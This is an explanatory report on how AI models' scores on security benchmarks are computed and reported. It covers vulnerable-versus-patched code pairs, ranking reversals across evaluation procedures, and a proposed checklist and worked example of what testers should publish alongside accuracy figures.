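GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have almost the same F1, but Grok judged more than twice as many pairs correctly. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions as vulnerable, but only 0.16 with the share it judged correctly. Random flagging alone produces this pattern, because a model that flags code with probability p on a balanced set has an expected F1 of about 2p/(1 + 2p), which rises with p.

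One weakness of pairwise accuracy is that a coin flip scores 25%, higher than 65 of the 68 models. Most models give both versions of the code the same verdict, so they rarely get a pair right by luck. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the number of reversed pairs from the number of correct ones. Random flagging should produce as many reversed pairs as correct ones, so its expected net score is zero at any flag rate. Qwen3-8B gets more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reverses about six times as many, so Opus has the higher net score. A low reversal rate alone proves little because, as *PatchCon* (2026) points out, models that flag almost everything rarely reverse a pair.

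The net score equals recall minus the false positive rate, or twice the balanced accuracy minus 100%. A tester can therefore calculate it without matching up the pairs, but matching them also shows how often the model gave both versions the same verdict. For 64 of the 68 models, the two verdicts agreed more often than they would if they were independent. The verdict depended largely on the text that both versions share, and the fix often did not change it. For 37 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

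A model that gives the same verdict on all code may still have information about which code is vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 67 models. On pairs of vulnerable and fixed code of nearly equal length, the classifiers typically ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious 78% of the time. The figure was only 50% to 57% for the verdicts of six models scored in the same way. But when the fix had removed code rather than added it, the classifiers' typical result fell to 55%, so they may have learned to recognize added safety checks rather than vulnerabilities.

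The extraction step can also create or hide a constant verdict. When Grok 4.3 graded the other models' responses, it labeled all 86 empty outputs "not vulnerable", so a model that returned nothing would look like one that calls all code safe. A modified version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote "vulnerable" on its verdict line for both versions of the code in 99% of pairs, but three grading models that read the full analysis agreed with that line only about two thirds of the time. The model got 0.6% of pairs right when scored from the verdict line and 16% to 18% when scored from the graders' readings.

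### More recent models with access to the whole program

*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, November 2026) tested the strongest models with published pair results. These models are close to the frontier, though more capable ones are now available. They judged 200 PrimeVul pairs and could search the rest of the program's code. One agent listed suspicious statements, and another tried to confirm each one. A function counted as vulnerable if the second agent confirmed at least one. The last column is calculated from the two flag rates.

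| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Correct pairs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest effort tested | 94% | 54% | 42.0% | about 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 89% | 52% | 39.0% | about 69% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84% | 61% | 29.5% | about 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 37% | 26.0% | about 61% |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 42% | 23% | 23.5% | about 60% |

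All of these models distinguish vulnerable from patched code better than chance, unlike those in CWE-Trace. However, most of the flaws were public by 2022, so the models may have seen some of the fixes in training. Opus, Sonnet and DeepSeek erred mostly by calling both versions vulnerable, while Qwen called both safe in 107 of the 200 pairs. Qwen's balanced accuracy is close to Sonnet's and DeepSeek's, so a user choosing between them would need to know how often each one flags code as vulnerable.

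Models with access to the whole program still flagged patched code, but many of those flags were for problems other than the one the patch fixed. When Pinzger and colleagues applied the lenient rule of Li and colleagues to Opus 5.5's results, the share of correct pairs rose from 42% to 75.5%. The other reported problems may include both real flaws that the fix left in place and false alarms. A model that flags both the vulnerable and the patched version for different, specific reasons isn't giving a constant answer, even though its verdicts match those of a model that always answers "vulnerable".

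The share of vulnerable functions in the test set affects the scores of even the best of these models. PrimeVul also has an unpaired test set in which about 3% of functions are vulnerable. If Opus 5.5 flagged functions there at the same rates, it would give about 28 correct warnings and 524 false ones per 1,000 functions. Its precision would be about 5% and its accuracy about 47%, compared with 97% accuracy for a model that calls everything safe. The real false alarm rate could be lower, because a function that recently needed a security fix is probably harder to recognize as safe than ordinary code.

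## What to publish alongside the accuracy figure

Multiple-choice scores can mislead as easily as accuracy figures for code judgments when readers can't see how a model lost its marks.

The statistics-exam study *Beyond Accuracy* shows how much a breakdown of responses adds to the accuracy figure. The researchers gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect, "no conclusion" (the model wrote something but chose no answer) and no response. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The last column, accuracy over valid answers, is not in the paper.

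| Model | Correct | Wrong | No conclusion | No response | Over all questions | Over valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49 | 7 | 14 | 3 | 67.1% | 87.5% |
| Claude 4 | 49 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 67.1% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49 | 19 | 5 | 0 | 67.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 49 | 19 | 5 | 0 | 67.1% | 72.1% |
| Grok 2-vision | 46 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 40 | 15 | 3 | 15 | 54.8% | 72.7% |

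Four models tie at 67.1% accuracy, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, gave 19 wrong answers, while another, GPT-5, gave only 7. GPT-5 may sometimes have been right not to give a conclusion, because one exam included questions that depended on earlier results the models couldn't see. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest accuracy of all 15 models, but it lost 15 of its 33 marks for blank answers. Counting only the questions each model answered, Gemini 2.0 was more accurate than Grok 2-vision.

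### Rankings that change with the procedure

The September 2026 audit shows that a ranking can be as fragile as a score. When Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models through their common procedure, every model except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three places on at least one of the eight benchmarks. The largest reordering was on MMLU computer security:

| Model | Original score | Original rank | Common procedure | New rank |
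|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Nemotron | 87% | 1 | 76% | 8 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 81% | 2 | 82% | 6 |
| Foundation-Sec | 80% | 3 | 76% | 9 |
| Llama-3.3 | 78% | 4 | 81% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 5 | 87% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 6 | 90% | 1 |
| Primus-Merged | 66% | 7 | 74% | 10 |
| Gemma-4 | 59% | 8 | 90% | 2 |
| Qwen3.6 | 57% | 9 | 88% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS | 36% | 10 | 86% | 5 |

The two rankings have a correlation of −0.47, so models that ranked high under the original procedure tended to rank low under the new one. Specialised security models held the top three places in the original ranking, while general models held the top five in the new one. A company choosing a security model from the original scores would have had good reason to pick Primus-Nemotron.

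With only 100 questions, the margin of error reaches about 7.5 points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. But chance in the selection of questions doesn't explain the reversal, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation (−0.71 to −0.25) is entirely below zero. The correlation was 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

Invalid outputs are only part of the explanation, because the common procedure changed the prompts, generation settings, extraction and grading together. Primus-Nemotron lost 11 points, which recovering missing answers can't explain, because it can't lower a model's accuracy over all questions. On MMLU, changing only the prompts and generation settings reordered the models about as much (rank correlation 0.25) as changing only the extraction (0.20).

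Readers often can't tell which procedure produced a score, because the documentation is missing or contradictory for 44 of the 72 settings (61%) that the auditors checked. None of the eight benchmarks documents its stop sequences. RedSage-Bench comes with two example programs that use different temperatures (the setting for randomness in decoding) and token limits. AthenaBench's severity score depends on the constant 7.7, which appears in a configuration file but not in the paper.

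Better benchmark documentation would help but wouldn't be enough. MMLU had one undocumented setting, the fewest of the eight benchmarks, and still had the largest reordering. Testers adapt benchmarks to new models, so they also need to publish the settings they used.

### A minimum report

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Counts of valid answers, refusals, abstentions, invalid outputs and evaluator-side failures | They separate missing knowledge from other causes of a zero, and let the reader apply a different scoring policy |
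| Accuracy over all questions, accuracy over valid answers, and coverage, each with its fraction | 75% means little if it is 3 out of 4 |
| Answer counts for each option, beside the key | They reveal a constant answer, which has full coverage |
| Recall for each option, or for vulnerable and safe code | It shows a preference that overall accuracy can hide |
| The exact prompt, with system prompt, solved examples and chat formatting | A single placeholder can stop a model from answering |
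| Decoding rule, token limit, stop sequences and reasoning effort | These settings can cut off an answer or change it |
| The extractor's code, or the judge model and its prompt | The same responses can score 0.3% or 80.0% |
| The denominator, and the value given to a missing answer | The same responses can score 0.2% or 100.0% |
| Exact model version and provider | One model name can cover several versions |
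| Date of the run | Providers change their models and filters |
| Account status and content-filter settings | A filter may block one account and not another |
| Stored raw responses | Other people can re-score them without asking the model again |

The provider matters even for models with downloadable weights. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one may limit how much text the model can read, and another may store its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. The network recommends comparing a small first run with published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.

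Testers have to record the account status themselves, because the software may not do it. Kassianik and colleagues had to add the date of their OpenAI verification by hand, because the headers of their Inspect logs didn't include it. Anyone who later opened those logs would see GPT-5.6 Sol's Cybench score rise sharply between two runs, but the headers wouldn't show that the account had changed between them.

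Raw responses also help to find errors in the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* reviewed every question that at most one of the 15 models got right, and found two wrong answers in one exam's key. Total scores would not have shown which questions to review.

Future models may train on published questions and answers, which is a good reason not to put everything online. A tester who keeps the questions private can still publish the counts and settings, and can store the responses for outside reviewers to re-score on request.

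### A worked report

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model answers security questions for a customer with an ordinary account, and uses a test of 500 four-option questions. All the entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and provider | Example-1, version of October 2, 2026, through the developer's own API |
| Date | November 12, 2026 |
| Account and filters | Standard account without security verification, filters on |
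| Prompt | Full text attached. Requires a last line with "Answer:" and a letter, and a best guess when unsure |
| Generation | Greedy decoding, limit of 4,096 tokens, no stop sequences |
| Extractor | Code attached. A person checked 50 responses and found no errors |
| Evaluator-side failures | 10 server errors that persisted after three retries, left out of n |
| Questions attempted (n) | 490 |
| Valid answers (v) | 400 |
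| Correct answers (c) | 300 |
| Refusals | 50 (38 blocks by the provider, 12 refusals in the model's own words) |
| Abstentions | 0 |
| Invalid outputs | 40 (finished responses that discuss the options without choosing one) |
| Accuracy over all questions | 300/490 = 61.2% (95% confidence interval 56.8% to 65.4%) |
| Accuracy over valid answers | 300/400 = 75.0% (95% confidence interval 70.5% to 79.0%) |
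| Coverage | 400/490 = 81.6% |
| Upper bound | (300 + 50 + 40)/490 = 79.6% |
| Missing answers | Count as wrong in the main figure |
| Raw responses | Stored, available to reviewers |

The main figure is 61.2%, because this customer would get neither the refused answers nor the unreadable ones. It is also the lower bound. Including the 10 questions lost to server errors would widen the bounds slightly, to 300/500 = 60.0% and 400/500 = 80.0%.

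The confidence interval and the bounds describe different kinds of uncertainty. The interval of 56.8% to 65.4% shows how much the score might change on another set of similar questions if the model kept failing to answer at the same rate. The upper bound shows how high the score could have been on these questions if the model had answered all of them. A reader who sees only the interval might wrongly conclude that the model can't know the answers to more than about 65% of such questions.

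The tester then compares the 400 valid answers with the key for the same questions:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option in the key | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Model's answers | 148 | 88 | 83 | 81 | 400 |
| Model's correct answers | 87 | 73 | 71 | 69 | 300 |
| Recall | 87% | 73% | 71% | 69% | 75% |

The model chose A 148 times, although A was correct only 100 times. Its mistakes are stronger evidence of a preference. On the 300 questions where the right answer was B, C or D, it made 87 mistakes, and 61 of them were A. Without a preference, about a third of the mistakes, or 29, would have been A. Recall is 16 points higher for A than the average for the other letters, which suggests that the model defaults to A on about 16% of these questions. Unusually plausible wrong options at A could also explain this pattern, so the tester should shuffle the options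 and ask again.

Two sentences should accompany these tables wherever the score appears:

> The model answered 61.2% of 490 questions correctly. It refused 50 and gave invalid outputs on 40. It was right on 75.0% of the 400 questions for which it gave a valid answer, and would have scored 79.6% overall if it had also answered the other 90 correctly. It chose A for 148 of its 400 valid answers, although A was correct for only 100, so part of its score may come from a tendency to choose A.

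### When to withhold a score

If the 40 invalid outputs had been cut off at the token limit, the tester should have raised the limit and rerun the test before publishing anything about the model's ability. The tester can leave the refusals as they are, because this customer would encounter them too.

A tester who withholds an accuracy figure should still publish the counts and the reason. An entry such as "Not measured, because the service rejected every request" helps the next person who wants to test that model. Leaving the model out without comment withholds that information and allows a tester to drop results selectively.

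Some studies set a minimum coverage, such as the 95% in the analysis of Humanity's Last Exam. The exact threshold is a convention. At 95% coverage, missing answers can account for at most 5 points of accuracy, which could reverse the order of two models that are 3 points apart but not of two that are 20 points apart.

In the worked report, coverage is 81.6%, well below 95%. The example model would score at most 79.6% even if all its missing answers were correct, so it would rank below a second model that answered every question and scored 85%. If the second model scored 70%, the missing answers could determine which model ranked higher. Even 97% coverage is a problem if the missing 3% are all the questions about exploiting a vulnerability and the tester wants to draw a conclusion about that topic.

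A fixed threshold is still useful if the tester chooses it before seeing any scores, because the tester then can't adjust it to favour a particular model. The International Network considers it best practice to agree on the whole plan in advance, including a draft of the results report.

If a tester repairs a run by trying ten prompts on the test questions and publishes the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The network considers tuning on the questions used for the final score to be one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, with a few more for first experiments.

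For a 500-question test, that split would leave only 100 to 150 questions for the final score and widen the margin of error from about 4 points to between 8 and 10. The network itself says that the number of tuning questions usually matters more than the percentage. If the aim is only to get readable answers, 50 questions are probably enough to tell a broken prompt from a working one. The tester can also choose the prompt by coverage, without looking at accuracy, and then run every model on the remaining 450. The report should list each prompt tried, why it was changed and what effect the change had.

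### Reading a score without these data

Most published scores come with only a few of these items. A reader can still check several things:

1. Is the score well below chance? If so, answers are probably missing or unreadable.
2. Is it close to what a constant answer would earn? The reader needs the distribution of the key for this, or the share of vulnerable samples.
3. Do the totals differ between models? If so, the tester has probably dropped some responses.
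4. Does a strong model score far below similar ones, or far below its own results on a related test? A fault in the procedure is more likely than a gap in one subject.
5. Do the scores come from generated text or from letter probabilities, and is it the same for all the models in the table?
6. For vulnerable-or-safe tasks, does the paper give results for safe code as well as vulnerable code?
7. When did the test take place, through which provider, and with what kind of account? For questions about attacks, a low score without this information could be a record of refusals.

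If the answers are unclear, it is most useful for a reader to request the raw responses to twenty questions the model got wrong. These would usually be enough to show any empty outputs, error messages or repeated refusals.

When the denominator includes all questions, low scores are less reliable evidence of a model's ability than high ones, because missing answers can only lower the score. A score of 85% is good evidence that the model can answer most of the questions, provided that the extractor and answer key are sound and the model hasn't seen the questions in training. A score of 30% may come from a weak model or from a broken run.

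### What current tools and guidance cover

Berriche and colleagues recommend publishing an "evaluation pipeline card" for each task in a benchmark, in a form that both people and software can read. Each task needs its own card because tasks in the same benchmark often follow different rules. The card describes the questions, prompt, generation settings, extraction, scoring, denominator, aggregation and known weaknesses. A separate record for each run holds the model version, the time and the results.

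The testing program Sayf-Eval is free to use. It stores the raw responses, extracted answers, score for each question, rate of invalid responses and settings. It can also export results to EveryEvalEver, a shared format and community repository for evaluation results. The export contains total scores and settings but no individual questions, so readers can use it to check whether two tests used the same procedure, not to re-score the responses.

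A paper that names a widely used testing program still needs to list its settings, because the LM Evaluation Harness, for example, supports more than one scoring method. Inspect's log may contain the reasons for missing answers, but its final accuracy figure leaves them out.

Official guidance on these questions is new. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a voluntary draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with public comments open until March 31. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results.

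In July 2026, the International Network, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, published guidance that builds on the NIST draft. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first best-practice document. The guidance states that summary figures such as mean accuracy are insufficient on their own, and it recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and any judge. It does not cover the interpretation of results or dedicated tests of refusals.

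| Item | Audit's card and run record | International Network's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Response categories | Rate of invalid responses | Systematic categories of failure, including refusals and format errors |
| Answer counts beside the key | No | No |
| Prompt and generation settings | Yes | Yes |
| Extractor or judge | Yes | Yes, with a human check of the judge |
| Denominator | Yes | No |
| Model version | Yes | Yes |
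| Content filters | No | Yes, with reasons for the choice |
| Account status | No | No |
| Raw responses | Yes | Yes |

Neither document would necessarily lead a tester to discover that a model answers A too often, or to record that an account passed a security check between two runs. Once the responses are stored, counting the answers takes a few lines of code. The account's status is easy to record on the day of the test but may be impossible to reconstruct a year later.
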